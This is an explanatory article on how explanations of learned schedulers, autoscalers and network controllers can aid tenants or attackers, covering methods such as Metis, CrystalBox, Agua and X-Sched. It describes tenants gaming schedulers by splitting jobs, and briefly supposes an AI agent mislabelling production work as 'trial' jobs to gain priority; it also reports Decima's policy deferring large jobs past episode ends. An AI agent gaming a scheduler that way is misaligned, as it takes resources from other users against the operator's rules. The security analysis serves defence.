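# Security risks of explaining learned resource-management policies in computing infrastructure

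## What is a learned resource-management policy, and what does it mean to explain one?

A resource manager is a program that divides computing resources, such as processor time, memory and network capacity, among the people and applications that need them. Engineers have mostly written its decision rules by hand, such as running jobs in order of arrival or adding a server when the existing ones pass 70% load. A learned controller is a resource manager whose decision rule is learned from data or simulation, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Researchers call the resulting rule a policy. It is often a neural network, with thousands of numerical weights that nobody can read as they would a handwritten rule. Researchers have therefore built methods that explain such policies to the operator, meaning the person or team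 that runs the infrastructure and answers for the controller's decisions.

Explaining how a system makes decisions can also help someone who wants to cheat it. Tenants, the customers and users whose work shares the same machines, compete for the resources the controller allocates, so at least some of them have a motive. Few experiments have tested this risk directly on learned schedulers, and much of the evidence comes from other kinds of model. Learned controllers are also still mostly research systems. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) reports that production infrastructure does not use reinforcement learning for this work at scale.

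### What resource managers decide

Scheduling determines which job runs next. If one researcher on a university cluster submits a simulation that will take all night and another submits a five-minute test, the scheduler determines who waits. Autoscaling determines how many servers an application gets. A site that sells concert tickets needs far more servers in the minute when sales open than an hour later. Placement determines which machine a program runs on. When a photo app starts a new copy of its image-recognition service, that copy needs a computer with a free graphics processor, preferably one that isn't already overloaded by someone else's database. Congestion control sets how fast a sender puts data on the network, so that a laptop backing up its files slows down when someone else in the house starts a video call.

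The labels overlap in the literature. For example, the survey *Reinforcement Learning-based Application Autoscaling in the Cloud* (2020) treats scheduling as the second stage of autoscaling. The system first chooses the number and type of machines, then assigns tasks to them.

Learned controllers also differ in how much of the decision they learn. *Learning to Score* (Asenov, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Kubernetes, a widely used program for running applications across many machines, places a new piece of work. It first filters out the machines that cannot take the work. Then it scores the rest by several hand-written rules (one favours nearly full machines, another favours machines that already hold the necessary files), adds up the scores and picks the machine with the highest total. Asenov and colleagues tested, in a simulator, a controller that keeps this routine and learns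 only the weight of each rule. An operator who wants to know why a job went to a particular machine can still read the rules and their weights. Other learned controllers replace the whole decision rule with a neural network, which leaves the operator no such scoring rules to read.

Three research systems of that more ambitious sort, or close to it, recur in later studies. *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) introduced DeepRM, a neural-network job scheduler trained and tested entirely in simulation. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2018) introduced Decima, which schedules data-processing jobs made up of dependent stages and caps the number of workers each job may hold. *Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning* (Rossi, Nardelli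 and Cardellini, 2019) introduced an autoscaler that changes both the number and the size of an application's containers, the isolated packages in which much cloud software runs. All three are old by the field's standards and now matter mainly as test subjects.

### One decision, step by step

In reinforcement learning, the state is what the controller observes at a given moment, an action is something it can do, and the reward is a number that scores what followed. The policy, usually written $\pi(s,a)$, gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards over time, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes distant rewards count for less. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) describes a network controller whose action is to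 send a stream of data to a certain port and whose reward reflects how long streams take to finish.

DeepRM is simple enough to follow through a whole decision. Its state consists of a chart of how much processor time and memory the running jobs will occupy over the next 20 time steps, the needs and durations of up to ten waiting jobs, and a count of any further jobs queued behind those ten. In a made-up example that fits the simulation, a three-step job occupies half of the processor capacity. Two jobs are waiting, one that needs 40% of the capacity for twelve steps and another that needs 30% for two steps, so there is room for either but not both.

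The network turns this state into eleven probabilities, one for each waiting slot and one for a "void" action that admits no job. Suppose the policy samples the slot holding the two-step job. The simulator schedules that job and, without advancing the clock, gives the policy the updated state. This time the policy samples void, so the clock advances by one step and the twelve-step job keeps waiting.

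At every time step, DeepRM receives a reward of $-\sum_j 1/T_j$, where the sum runs over all jobs still in the system, running or waiting, and $T_j$ is the duration of job $j$. With jobs of three, two and twelve steps present, the reward is $-(1/3+1/2+1/12)$, or about $-0.92$. Delaying the two-step job by one step adds six times the penalty of delaying the twelve-step job by one step. The penalties add up over time to the total slowdown of all jobs, where a job's slowdown is the time from its arrival to its completion divided by its duration. For example, a two-step job that finishes six steps after it arrives has a slowdown of 3.

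Training repeats such episodes on a large scale. Mao and colleagues simulated each of 100 job sequences twenty times per round, then adjusted the network's weights to make actions that led to better-than-average totals more likely. A thousand rounds at 80 seconds each took a little over 22 hours. The scheduler learned to favour short jobs, although nobody had programmed it to. Less obviously, it also learned to hold back some jobs that the cluster had room for. In a test where jobs arrived slightly faster than the cluster could serve them, DeepRM did this in 23.4% of time steps, and nearly all the jobs it held back were long. Short jobs outnumbered long ones four to one in that simulation, so keeping space free for the next short job lowered the average slowdown but made the owners of long jobs wait longer.

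Changing the reward changes the policy. When the same team trained DeepRM to minimise average completion time instead, completion time on an overloaded cluster fell from 17.55 steps to 15.08, but average slowdown rose from 2.81 to 4.16. *A Deep Q-learning Scaling Policy for Elastic Application Deployment* (Rossi, 2021) shows a larger effect for an autoscaler, also in simulation. The autoscaler's state is the number of running copies of an application and their processor load, and its actions are to remove a copy, do nothing or add one. With all the reward's weight on speed, the neural-network version ran 6.63 copies on average and missed its response-time target 1% of the time. With all the weight on saving resources, it ran 1.58 copies and missed the target 88% of the time.

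Rewards can also produce unintended behaviour. While developing Decima, Mao and colleagues found that if training episodes ended at a predictable moment, the policy put off large jobs until after the end, when no penalty applied. In continuous operation, those jobs would have been postponed indefinitely. The team fixed this by ending episodes at random times. Decima's network has only 12,736 adjustable numbers, which is very few for a neural network, but an operator still would not have spotted the problem by reading them.

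### What counts as an explanation

If the owner of the twelve-step job asks why it has not started, an answer about that job at that moment is a local explanation. A global explanation describes how the policy behaves in general, for instance that it holds long jobs back when the cluster is busy. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), which covers more than 250 papers, adds a type between these two that explains a particular sequence of decisions.

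Explanations can also be post-hoc or intrinsic. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a finished policy. An intrinsic explanation needs no separate method because the policy itself is readable, for example as a short list of rules. *TREX* (2026) notes that such policies are limited to structures people can naturally follow. A readable policy can still perform well. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its program-writing system AlphaEvolve had found a simple heuristic for Borg, the scheduler of Google's data centres. The heuristic had been in production for over a year and, by the company's own figure, recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. It is ordinary code, and Google listed ease of reading and debugging among its advantages. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) found no other production deployment among the comparable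 systems whose evaluations it discusses.

Most post-hoc explanations of a controller take one of three forms.

- **Feature attribution** scores how much each input contributed to a decision. For the waiting job it might put most of the weight on the job's length, some on the backlog and almost none on its memory needs. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common way to get such scores, which is to disturb one part of the input and watch how the policy's output changes.
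- **A surrogate** is a simpler model that imitates the policy so that people can read it. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) does this for a cluster scheduler: the neural network produces examples of inputs and decisions, and a decision tree learns from them. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) likewise trains a readable scheduler on the decisions of a reinforcement-learning one.
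- **A counterfactual explanation** states a nearby input for which the decision would have been different: "a job of three steps would have started at once." Saulières notes that work on reinforcement learning has neglected this form.

How much to trust a surrogate depends on its fidelity, the share of recorded states in which it chooses the same action as the policy it approximates. *ReShap* (2026) reports this measure for its surrogates. Cheng and colleagues instead use "fidelity" to mean how much the controller's performance drops when the inputs that an explanation marks as critical are removed. That definition suits attributions, which don't choose actions and so can't be checked for agreement with the policy.

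A surrogate can have a high agreement rate and still miss an important part of a policy's behavior. For example, a surrogate of DeepRM that got everything right except the holding back of long jobs could still match the real policy in more than three quarters of time steps in the overloaded test. An operator who relied on it would never learn that DeepRM holds back long jobs, which is the most distinctive thing the scheduler does. A readable policy avoids this problem because the policy is its own explanation, but it also discloses the whole policy to anyone who reads it.

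### Who is involved, and what can go wrong

Five parties matter, and they differ a good deal in what they can observe and influence. Telemetry here means the measurements of load, delay and utilisation that a controller observes.

| Party | Can observe | Can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, who builds and trains the controller | The model, its training data and its reward | The policy itself, and the explanation tools that come with it |
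| Operator | Telemetry, decisions and explanations, often the model too | Settings, limits and overrides, and whether the controller stays switched on |
| Auditor, who checks the controller on someone else's behalf | Records, explanations and whatever model access the operator grants | The operator's later choices, but no live decision |
| Tenant | The waiting times, speed and cost of their own work, and any explanation they receive | The size, timing and declared needs of their own jobs, and so part of the telemetry |
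| Outside attacker | Response times of public services, and anything that leaks | Traffic to those services, and telemetry if they break into the monitoring system |

One person can hold two of these roles. A dishonest tenant, for example, is an attacker with a valid account. Security researchers also sort attackers by knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. Most tenants have black-box knowledge at best, because they see only their own share of the inputs. Most are also not attackers. Khilji and colleagues stress that co-tenants are ordinarily independent workloads competing for the same machines, and that a burst of honest traffic can hurt a controller even without an adversary. To model a deliberate attack, they altered the learned policy's inputs but not the true state of the cluster. Such an attack requires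 access to the telemetry, which is much more access than a tenant gets by submitting unusual jobs.

Attackers' goals also vary. A tenant may want a larger share of resources than the operator's rules intend. For example, if the scheduler favours short jobs, the tenant can split one long job into many short ones. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026) raises a similar concern about supercomputers that serve AI agents. If the scheduler gives priority to jobs labelled "trial", an agent can use that label for production work. The system still works, but other users wait longer.

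An attacker may instead aim to degrade service, possibly gaining nothing except the damage. They could time bursts of traffic so that an autoscaler keeps adding servers too late and removing them too early, leaving the victims with slow pages or a larger bill.

In policy extraction, an attacker builds a working replica of the policy from the controller's answers or explanations. The developer loses any advantage gained by training the policy, and the attacker can rehearse the other attacks on the replica without the operator seeing.

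The remaining harm falls on privacy. A controller's state is full of other people's work. DeepRM's includes the needs and durations of up to ten waiting jobs, whoever owns them, so an attribution that tells one tenant "the backlog counted heavily against you" also tells that tenant how crowded the cluster is. A more detailed one might give away the size of a competitor's job. (This is an inference from DeepRM's inputs and not the result of an experiment.)

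An explanation can be dangerous in one of these respects and harmless in another. For example, the counterfactual about the three-step job gives a tenant nearly all the information they need to jump the queue, but very little that would help them copy the policy.

### Marginal gain

A successful attack by someone who holds an explanation does not show that the explanation helped. The attacker might have managed just as well by submitting a few dozen test jobs and timing them. The relevant quantity is the marginal gain, what the explanation adds to an attack in comparison with the same attacker without it:

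$$\text{marginal gain} = S(\text{access and explanation}) - S(\text{access alone})$$

Here $S$ is some measure of the attacker's success, such as the share of attempts that work or the extra processor time obtained. The attacker's goal, skill and number of attempts must be the same with and without the explanation. If a tenant jumps the queue in 60% of attempts with an explanation and in 55% without one, the explanation adds only five percentage points. If both attackers eventually succeed, the explanation may still reduce the effort needed, for example from four hundred test jobs to forty.

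The result depends heavily on how good the attacker without the explanation is. If that attacker can only guess at random, the experiment will show a large gain from almost any explanation. Weak baselines have also exaggerated the benefits of learned controllers. When Khilji and colleagues replaced the basic autoscaler that came with Rossi's simulator with one that behaves like the Kubernetes autoscaler, the learned system's advantage under delayed telemetry shrank about fortyfold.

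A post-hoc explanation should be of almost no use to a white-box attacker, since anyone who holds the model can run the explanation method themselves. It is more useful to a black-box tenant, who lacks that access. An explanation can even leave an attacker worse off if it comes from a surrogate that matches the policy poorly, because the attacker may then pursue a weakness that the real policy does not have.

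## How do explanation methods for schedulers and controllers work, and what do they disclose?

How much an explanation helps an attacker depends on what it contains. Some methods produce a controller's decision rules, including exact numbers. Others show which goal a decision served or how busy the system was. Researchers have tested most of these methods on controllers that set video quality, set sending rates or divide up mobile-network capacity. Only *Multi-level Explanation of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Scheduling* (Zhang, Wang and Zomaya, 2022) explains a learned scheduler for a computing cluster.

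### Distilling a policy into a decision tree

*Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2020) introduced Metis, a tool that turns a neural policy into a decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests such as "is the buffer below four seconds?". Researchers still compare newer methods with it. Its designers tried it on AuTO, a learned controller that sets the priority, speed limit and route of data flows in a data centre, and on Pensieve, which picks the picture quality for the next few seconds of a video. Pensieve serves a single viewer, so it is at most loosely related to a scheduler.

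Metis first runs the neural policy and records which action it takes in each state. A decision tree fitted to these records will make some mistakes, and a mistake can lead to states that the neural policy never visited, for which the tree has no examples. When the tree deviates from the neural policy, Metis therefore hands control back to the policy, records what it does from there, and fits the tree again. It repeats this until the tree closely matches the policy.

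Some mistakes cost much more than others, and an ordinary tree-fitting program treats them all alike. To correct for this, Metis draws a new training set from its records, in which a state $s$ with its action $a$ appears with probability

$$p(s,a)\propto\Big(V^{(\pi^*)}(s)-\min_{a'\in A}Q^{(\pi^*)}(s,a')\Big)\cdot\mathbb{1}\big((s,a)\in\mathcal{D}\big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the neural policy, $A$ is the set of possible actions and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of records. $V(s)$ is the total reward that the policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a')$ is the expected total if it takes action $a'$ first and then follows the policy. The last factor is 1 for recorded pairs and 0 for all others. The bracket is therefore the expected reward lost by making the worst possible choice in that state. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the worst choice lowers the expected reward from 10 to 9 when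 the buffer is full, but from 10 to −40 when the buffer is nearly empty, because the picture freezes. Metis is then fifty times as likely to pick the record with the nearly empty buffer. In the designers' test, this step improved viewing quality on 73% of the network recordings, with a median improvement of 1.5% over all of them.

Finally, Metis prunes branches that add a lot of size to the tree for little accuracy. The Pensieve tree could grow to 1,000 end points, and pruning it to 200 reduced performance by less than 0.6%. The designers kept 2,000 end points in each AuTO tree. That is more than anyone will read in full, but an operator can still follow the path of a single decision.

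The finished trees agreed with Pensieve on 84.3% of its decisions and with AuTO on 93.6% of its decisions about long flows. Their performance was within 0.6% of Pensieve's and within 2% of AuTO's, so most of the disagreements evidently had little effect. That is reassuring for an operator who wants a good replacement, but someone who uses the Pensieve tree to predict the controller's next action would still be wrong about one time in six.

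The tree shows which inputs are tested first and the exact values at which the decision changes. The Pensieve tree first tests the quality of the previous video segment, then the buffer and the recent network speed. The designers also found that the tree copied a flaw in Pensieve. On a steady connection of 3,000 kilobits per second, the best choice is always the 2,850 level, but Pensieve picked it only 0.4% of the time and kept jumping between 1,850 and 4,300. An attacker could notice this without the tree by counting Pensieve's choices. The tree was more useful for fixing the flaw. The designers added examples of the neglected levels to the training data and got a tree that beat the original by about 1% on average.

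Metis also lets the operator discard the neural network and run the tree instead. The AuTO tree makes decisions about 27 times faster than the neural network and fits on a programmable network card. If the tree has replaced the neural network, a leak of the tree would expose the controller itself, not just an approximation of it.

### Rules for a cluster scheduler

Decima, the learned scheduler for multi-stage data-processing jobs, scores every stage of every job whenever a worker becomes free and gives the worker to the stage with the highest score. It therefore has a very large number of possible actions. Zhang and colleagues split the task of imitating Decima into two smaller problems, choosing which job gets the worker and choosing which stage of that job to run.

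They first described each job in terms that cluster operators already use. Six of the seven inputs are running times and task counts, measured for the whole job, for its longest chain of dependent stages, and for the smallest stage that is ready to run. The seventh is locality, meaning that the free worker is already set up for the job and can skip the start-up delay.

A decision tree trained on these inputs needed only one test, whether a job was local to the free worker. If it was, Decima gave it the worker about 89% of the time. To explain the remaining choices, the team trained a random forest, a group of decision trees that vote, to predict which of two jobs Decima would choose. In one example, one job's smallest ready stage had 2 tasks and the other's had 580. Decima chose the job with the 2-task stage, and the forest predicted this choice largely by comparing these two numbers.

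The forest got 88% of the pairs right in a run it had not seen in training. This result is weaker than it sounds because Decima picks one job out of many. If its errors were independent, a model with 88% accuracy on pairs would correctly compare the chosen job with all of ten rivals only 28% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, so the real figure may well be higher. The evidence is also thin, because the forest was trained on four runs of 30 benchmark jobs and tested on one, all on five workers.

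The team checked which of three familiar rules best matched Decima's choice of stage within a job. First come, first served matched 71% of choices when the job was local to the worker, and running the shortest stage first matched 83% when it wasn't.

In short, the explanation is that a free worker usually stays with its current job, and otherwise goes to a job with a small stage ready to run. A tenant can exploit this without understanding neural networks. Zhang and colleagues split one job's stage of 13 identical tasks into a stage of 1 task and a stage of 12. Decima scheduled the small stage early, which made the worker local to the job, and the worker then tended to stay for the rest of it. The job finished 8.7% faster. Nine of the ten jobs they altered in this way finished faster, with an average benefit of 11.3%.

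This is the most direct evidence so far that an explanation of a learned scheduler contains something a tenant can exploit. It doesn't show how much the explanation helped, though, because nobody compared these results with those of a tenant who had no explanation. Schedulers commonly favor short jobs, so an experienced user might well try splitting a job without being shown an explanation. The team also warned that splitting jobs might slow down other people's work, but did not report by how much.

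The pairwise comparisons also carry a privacy risk. An operator who gave one to the owner of the losing job would reveal the winning job's running time and task count. The paper's explanations are meant for administrators, who can already see this information.

For comparison, Zhang and colleagues computed a saliency map, a kind of feature attribution, for the same decision, using a method from research on attacking neural networks. Nearly all its scores were close to zero. An operator would learn little from it about Decima's general strategy, and a tenant would struggle to turn it into a plan.

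### Finding the connections that matter

A decision tree suits a controller that makes one decision from a few measurements, but it works less well for a central controller, which may set the routes of all the traffic in a network at once. For such systems, Metis uses a hypergraph, a graph in which a single edge can join any number of points. In a routing problem, each link is a point and each route is an edge that joins all the links it uses. In the matrix $I$, the entry $I_{ev}$ is 1 if route $e$ uses link $v$ and 0 if it doesn't.

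Metis then looks for a second matrix $W$, called a mask, which works like a panel of dimmer switches. Each entry turns the influence of one connection between a route and a link up or down. Metis chooses the settings by solving

$$\min_W\; D(Y_W,Y_I)+\lambda_1\sum_{v,e}|W_{ev}|+\lambda_2H(W)\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le W_{ev}\le I_{ev}$$

$$H(W)=-\sum_{v,e}\big(W_{ev}\log W_{ev}+(1-W_{ev})\log(1-W_{ev})\big)$$

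$Y_I$ is the controller's output with its normal inputs and $Y_W$ its output with the masked ones. $D$ measures how far apart they are, as $\sum Y_W\log(Y_W/Y_I)$ for discrete choices and as a squared difference for continuous ones. This term stops Metis from dimming anything that would change the routes. The sum after $\lambda_1$ rewards dimming as much as possible, so that only a few connections stand out. $H(W)$ is largest when every switch sits at one half, so penalising it pushes each switch towards fully on or fully off. The operator sets $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to get a shorter or longer list of critical connections.

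The designers applied this method to RouteNet, a learned routing system, on a small model of a national research network. The method gave a high score, 0.878, to the link from node 10 to node 9 on a route from node 7 to node 12. An alternative route was the same length but included a badly congested link. Anyone who has the network map and sees that score can guess that the alternative was congested, since length can't explain the choice.

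Masks also disclose the overall pattern of load. When the designers added up the scores on each link, the totals correlated with the link's traffic at 0.81. They presented this as a sign that the explanations were reasonable, which it is for an operator, but an outsider could use the same totals as a rough traffic map. Part of the correlation is probably mechanical, because a busy link tends to lie on many routes and therefore has more scores to add up.

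Since a mask has no agreement rate, the designers tested whether it helps an operator choose between two detours when traffic has to move off a route. The scores correctly indicated the detour with the lower delay in 72% of 750 cases and came very close in another 19%. The designers also described, but didn't test, how to apply the method to a cluster scheduler such as Decima, with the stages of a job as points and the dependencies between them as edges.

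### Splitting the expected reward

Knowing which inputs mattered doesn't always explain a decision. *CrystalBox* (Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, 2024) gives an example from video streaming, where a learned controller chose medium quality in one situation and high quality in another very similar one. LIME, a widely used feature attribution method, highlighted recent transfer times, segment sizes and the buffer for both choices in both situations.

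CrystalBox explains a decision by its expected consequences instead. It relies on the fact that rewards in computer systems are usually sums of separate goals. For video these are high quality, few changes of quality and few stalls. For congestion control they are throughput, delay and lost data. With $n$ goals, the total reward that the controller can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ splits up in the same way:

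$$Q(s,a)=Q_1(s,a)+\dots+Q_n(s,a)$$

$$Q_i(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\,r_i(k)\Big]$$

Here $r_i(k)$ is the part of the reward that belongs to goal $i$, received $k$ steps after the decision. The expectation covers everything that may happen while the controller follows its usual policy. The explanation is the list of $Q_i$ values for an action, which the operator can compare with the list for an alternative. With made-up numbers, high quality might score 8 for the picture, −0.5 for changes and −4 for stalls, a total of 3.5. Medium quality might score 6, −0.5 and −0.2, a total of 5.3. The comparison shows that the controller avoided high quality because of the risk of stalls, which is also what CrystalBox found in the first of the two situations.

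These values depend on future network conditions, so CrystalBox can only estimate them. It replays recorded network conditions with the trained policy in control, adds up the reward for each goal separately, and trains a second neural network to predict the totals, without changing the policy. Some replays start with an action the policy would not have chosen, so that the predictions also cover alternatives.

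Patel and colleagues tested the method on a video controller and on Aurora, a learned congestion controller. They measured fidelity as the squared error between predicted and actual totals on recordings not used in training. For every goal in both systems, CrystalBox had lower errors than two methods that estimate the totals by running sample simulations. It took under 10 milliseconds, while the simulations took 50 to 250. These errors cannot be compared with the 84.3% agreement of a Metis tree, because CrystalBox predicts rewards while the tree imitates choices.

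CrystalBox's explanations reveal the operator's priorities. In one test, the team used them to find out why a video controller lowered the quality in seemingly good conditions. When the weight on stalls was 100, the risk of stalls accounted for most of these drops. At weights of 25 or 10, there were fewer drops, and stalls were less often the reason. A reader with enough such explanations could presumably estimate the weights. The explanations contain no thresholds, so they are much less useful for finding out exactly how large a job can be before it has to wait.

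Splitting expected reward into its components would suit an autoscaler that balances speed against cost, as Rossi's does. The split could show the operator that the autoscaler did not add a server because of the cost. The same explanation, sent to a tenant, would reveal that the operator puts savings ahead of that tenant's response times. This application remains untested.

### Naming what the controller responds to

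By 2025 the main complaint about tree-based explanations was that people could not read them. In *Agua*, Patel, Han and colleagues (2025) used Trustee, a successor to Metis, to explain Gelato, a learned controller for streaming live television. The resulting tree had 195 tests, and a pruned version still had 61. One decision passed through seven of those 61, which checked buffer levels, segment sizes and upcoming video qualities at different moments.

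Their own method, Agua, explains decisions through named concepts such as "rapidly depleting buffer". It uses two steps to imitate the controller:

$$f'(x)=W^{\top}\delta(h(x))+b$$

$h(x)$ is the controller's internal representation of its input $x$, a list of numbers that its neural network computes before choosing an action. The function $\delta$ converts these numbers into scores for each concept. The weights $W$ and constants $b$ then combine the scores into a prediction of the controller's action. Because this last step is a weighted sum, an operator can see how much each concept contributed to the prediction.

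To obtain the concepts, a large language model reads a survey of the field and proposes a list, which the operator edits. The final lists had sixteen concepts for video and eight for congestion control. The language model then describes each recorded state in words, and a second model measures how similar in meaning each description is to each concept. Agua grades each similarity as low, medium or high. It trains $\delta$ to predict these grades from $h(x)$, then trains the weighted sum to reproduce the controller's actions, with a penalty that keeps the number of influential concepts small. The language model is not used after training.

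In one case, Gelato picked a low quality even though the buffer was recovering. Agua attributed the choice mainly to "extreme network degradation", with a small contribution from "recent network improvement". The team checked the data and found that the time to deliver a segment had risen from one second to three and then fallen to two, which fits both labels. Agua can also show which concepts would have needed to be stronger or weaker for Gelato to pick medium quality, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation, though without numbers.

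Patel and colleagues report fidelity of 93 to 99% for Agua. In the best configuration, Agua matched 98.3% of Gelato's decisions and 93.6% of Aurora's. It also matched LUCID on all 450 test samples, though LUCID is a classifier that detects traffic-flooding attacks, not a resource manager. Trustee's full trees scored 94.6% on Gelato, 21.5% on Aurora and 99.1% on LUCID.

The gap on Aurora is striking, but Trustee works from the raw inputs, while Agua works from $h(x)$, after the controller's own network has done much of the computation. High agreement shows that the concept scores carry enough information to recover the action, but not that the concept names fully describe that information. The Agua team notes that when several lines of reasoning lead to the same output, a post-hoc explanation may describe the wrong one.

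Agua's output describes conditions in general terms, without thresholds. It still reveals a fair amount about the current state of the network, because its concepts for congestion control include "high network utilization" and "increasing packet loss". It can also reveal a weakness in the controller. Aurora kept slowing down on a steady connection, and Agua showed that Aurora was responding to "rapidly increasing latency" that wasn't there. The team fixed this by giving Aurora a longer history of measurements. Without such a fix, the same explanation would suggest to a rival sender that small delays can make Aurora give up its share of the link.

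### Recording actions and their effects

Two methods for mobile networks start from what happened after each action. In *EXPLORA*, Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues (2023) studied learned controllers that divide a base station's radio capacity among three "slices": ordinary broadband, sensors and other machines, and traffic that cannot tolerate delay. For each slice, the controller chooses an amount of capacity and one of three rules for sharing it among users. This controller is among the most similar to a cluster scheduler of the systems in this section.

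Standard explanation methods failed on the controller. It receives ninety measurements at a time, which a separate network first compresses into a few numbers that mean nothing to a person. SHAP, a popular feature attribution method, could score only the compressed numbers, and it took hours even with few users. Tree models predicted between 19% and 59% of the controller's actions, depending on the set-up, which was worse than the trees Metis built for video.

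EXPLORA builds a graph of actions and their results instead of linking inputs to actions. Each node is an action, such as a particular division of capacity with particular sharing rules. The node also records the data rate, packets sent and waiting data of every slice after that action. An arrow joins each action to the one the controller took next. EXPLORA then compares the measurements at the two ends of each arrow and sorts the arrows into four groups, according to whether the controller changed the capacity, the sharing rule, both or neither. A small decision tree summarises which changes in the measurements go with which group. An operator might learn, for instance, that the controller changes both settings at once when it needs to raise the data rate.

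The team tested the graph by using it to improve the controller. Agreement with the policy is not the natural test, because the graph is a log of what the controller did. When the controller was about to take an action that had performed poorly before, EXPLORA replaced it with one that had performed better. On a large network emulator, this raised the median data rate by 4% and the rate at the tail of the distribution by 10%.

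Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues (2025) found EXPLORA's numerical output hard to understand, so *SYMBXRL* replaces the numbers with short logical statements. For example, inc(users, Q4) means that the number of users rose to a value in the top quarter of those seen so far. A graph again shows which actions tend to follow which. The team applied the method to the slicing controller that EXPLORA had explained and to one that decides which users a large antenna array serves. Operators can use the same notation to give the controller instructions, such as not to schedule users from a certain group. When the team used the graph to replace poor actions with better ones the controller had taken in the past, the median total reward rose by 12%.

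Of all the methods here, EXPLORA discloses the most about other people's traffic, because its graph consists of traffic measurements. If a slice belongs to one customer, such as a factory that uses it to connect sensors, the graph shows how much those sensors transmit and how long their data waits. SYMBXRL's statements are coarser. A reader learns that the factory's traffic is unusually high for that factory, but not how high. But SYMBXRL's notation can refer to individual users, unlike averages over a whole slice.

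### Advice for tenants

The methods described so far explain decisions to the operator, who could look up most of the disclosed information anyway. *Trustworthy Scheduling for Big Data Applications* (Tomaras, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) presents X-Sched, a system that gives explanations to the people who submit the work. A user requests a container with a set amount of memory, processor cores and copies. If the task then misses its deadline, X-Sched tells the user which requests would have been sufficient.

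X-Sched uses a random forest trained on past tasks. For a deadline $d$ and a predicted running time $T$, a configuration counts as schedulable if $d-T\ge 0$. When the forest predicts that a request will fail, X-Sched searches its trees for schedulable configurations that are close to the original request, change few settings, differ from one another and are possible in practice. It stops searching a branch once it has found such a configuration. It then returns a set of counterfactual explanations, such as "add two cores and two copies".

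X-Sched explains a model that forecasts deadlines, not a learned scheduling policy. The model's inputs describe the user's own container, and it assumes that containers don't share resources, so X-Sched's advice doesn't reveal how busy the cluster currently is. Tenants do learn roughly where the boundary lies between success and failure for their own task. The system is meant to show them this, and it mainly helps them avoid paying for more resources than they need or requesting too few.

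The quality of the advice is uncertain. Tomaras and colleagues show that the suggested configurations cluster around the original request, but they do not report the forest's accuracy. In their data, a day of records from an Alibaba cluster, tasks with more cores took slightly longer on average because users request more cores for heavier tasks. A model trained on such records can learn what successful requests looked like without learning how an extra core would affect a given task.

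This kind of advice would disclose more if it were connected to a scheduler that accounts for all tenants' jobs. A message such as "with two fewer cores, your job would start now" depends on how much capacity is free, so a tenant who collected enough of these messages could track the cluster's load over the day.

### What each output discloses

None of these papers was meant to measure disclosure, so the entries below are inferences from the form of each output. "Thresholds" are values at which a decision changes, and "current load" includes other tenants' recent traffic or jobs.

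| Method | Output | Intended reader | Thresholds | Influential inputs | Objectives | Current load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metis, tree | Flowchart that imitates the policy | Operator | Yes, exact for the tree | Yes | Only by guesswork | No |
| Metis, mask | Score for each connection between a route and a link | Operator | No | Yes, as critical connections | No | Yes, roughly, per link |
| Rules by Zhang and colleagues | Job comparisons and familiar scheduling rules | Operator | Yes, in the job comparisons | Yes | Partly, as a preference for small stages | Yes, the size of competing jobs |
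| CrystalBox | Expected reward for each goal | Operator | No | No | Yes | Indirectly, through forecasts |
| Agua | Contribution of each named concept | Operator | No | Yes, as concepts | Partly | Yes, in words |
| EXPLORA | Graph of actions with the measurements that followed | Operator | No | No, it shows effects | Partly | Yes, in detail, per slice |
| SYMBXRL | Logical statements and a graph of actions | Operator | Only as quarters of the observed range | Yes | Partly | Yes, coarsely |
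| X-Sched | Configurations predicted to meet a deadline | Tenant | Yes, roughly, for the tenant's own task | Yes, among the container settings | No | No |

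## How are resource managers attacked when no explanation is available?

An attacker without an explanation can still read the documentation, submit test jobs and time them. Attacks made this way are the baseline for judging what an explanation adds. The clearest examples involve hand-written rules, which still govern most production infrastructure. Khilji and colleagues cite Google's Borg, which packs jobs onto machines by priority under engineered rules, and Google's Autopilot, which scales applications using recent usage statistics and a model trained on past data. The default autoscalers in Kubernetes compare one load measurement with a threshold. Reinforcement learning's most credible results are in load balancing and simple scaling, but conventional rules already work well there, so operators gain little by replacing them. For more general resource allocation, Khilji and colleagues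 found evidence only from simulations.

### Exploiting a rule that anyone can read

Suppose several virtual machines share one processor, and the scheduler measures their use by checking at fixed intervals which one is running and attributing the whole interval to it. A tenant whose program happened to be idle at every check would have no recorded use, however busy it was in between, and the scheduler would keep giving it priority. To exploit this, the tenant has to know how the scheduler measures use, not just that it is meant to share the processor fairly. If the scheduler measured exact running times instead, even a tenant who had read the whole rule would find no such gap.

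Attackers can also use placement rules to try to share a physical machine with a particular victim, either to slow the victim down or to learn something from the shared hardware. Schedulers that filter and score machines, as Kubernetes does, often let users state preferences, known as affinities, for certain kinds of machine or for running near certain other work. Honest users need affinities, since an application runs faster next to its database. But an attacker who can guess what the victim requested can request the same. If only four machines in a cluster of a hundred have the graphics processor that the victim needs, requesting that processor raises the attacker's chance of sharing the victim's machine from about one in a hundred to one in four. The attacker can learn from the scheduler's rule which preferences count, but also needs to know something about the victim.

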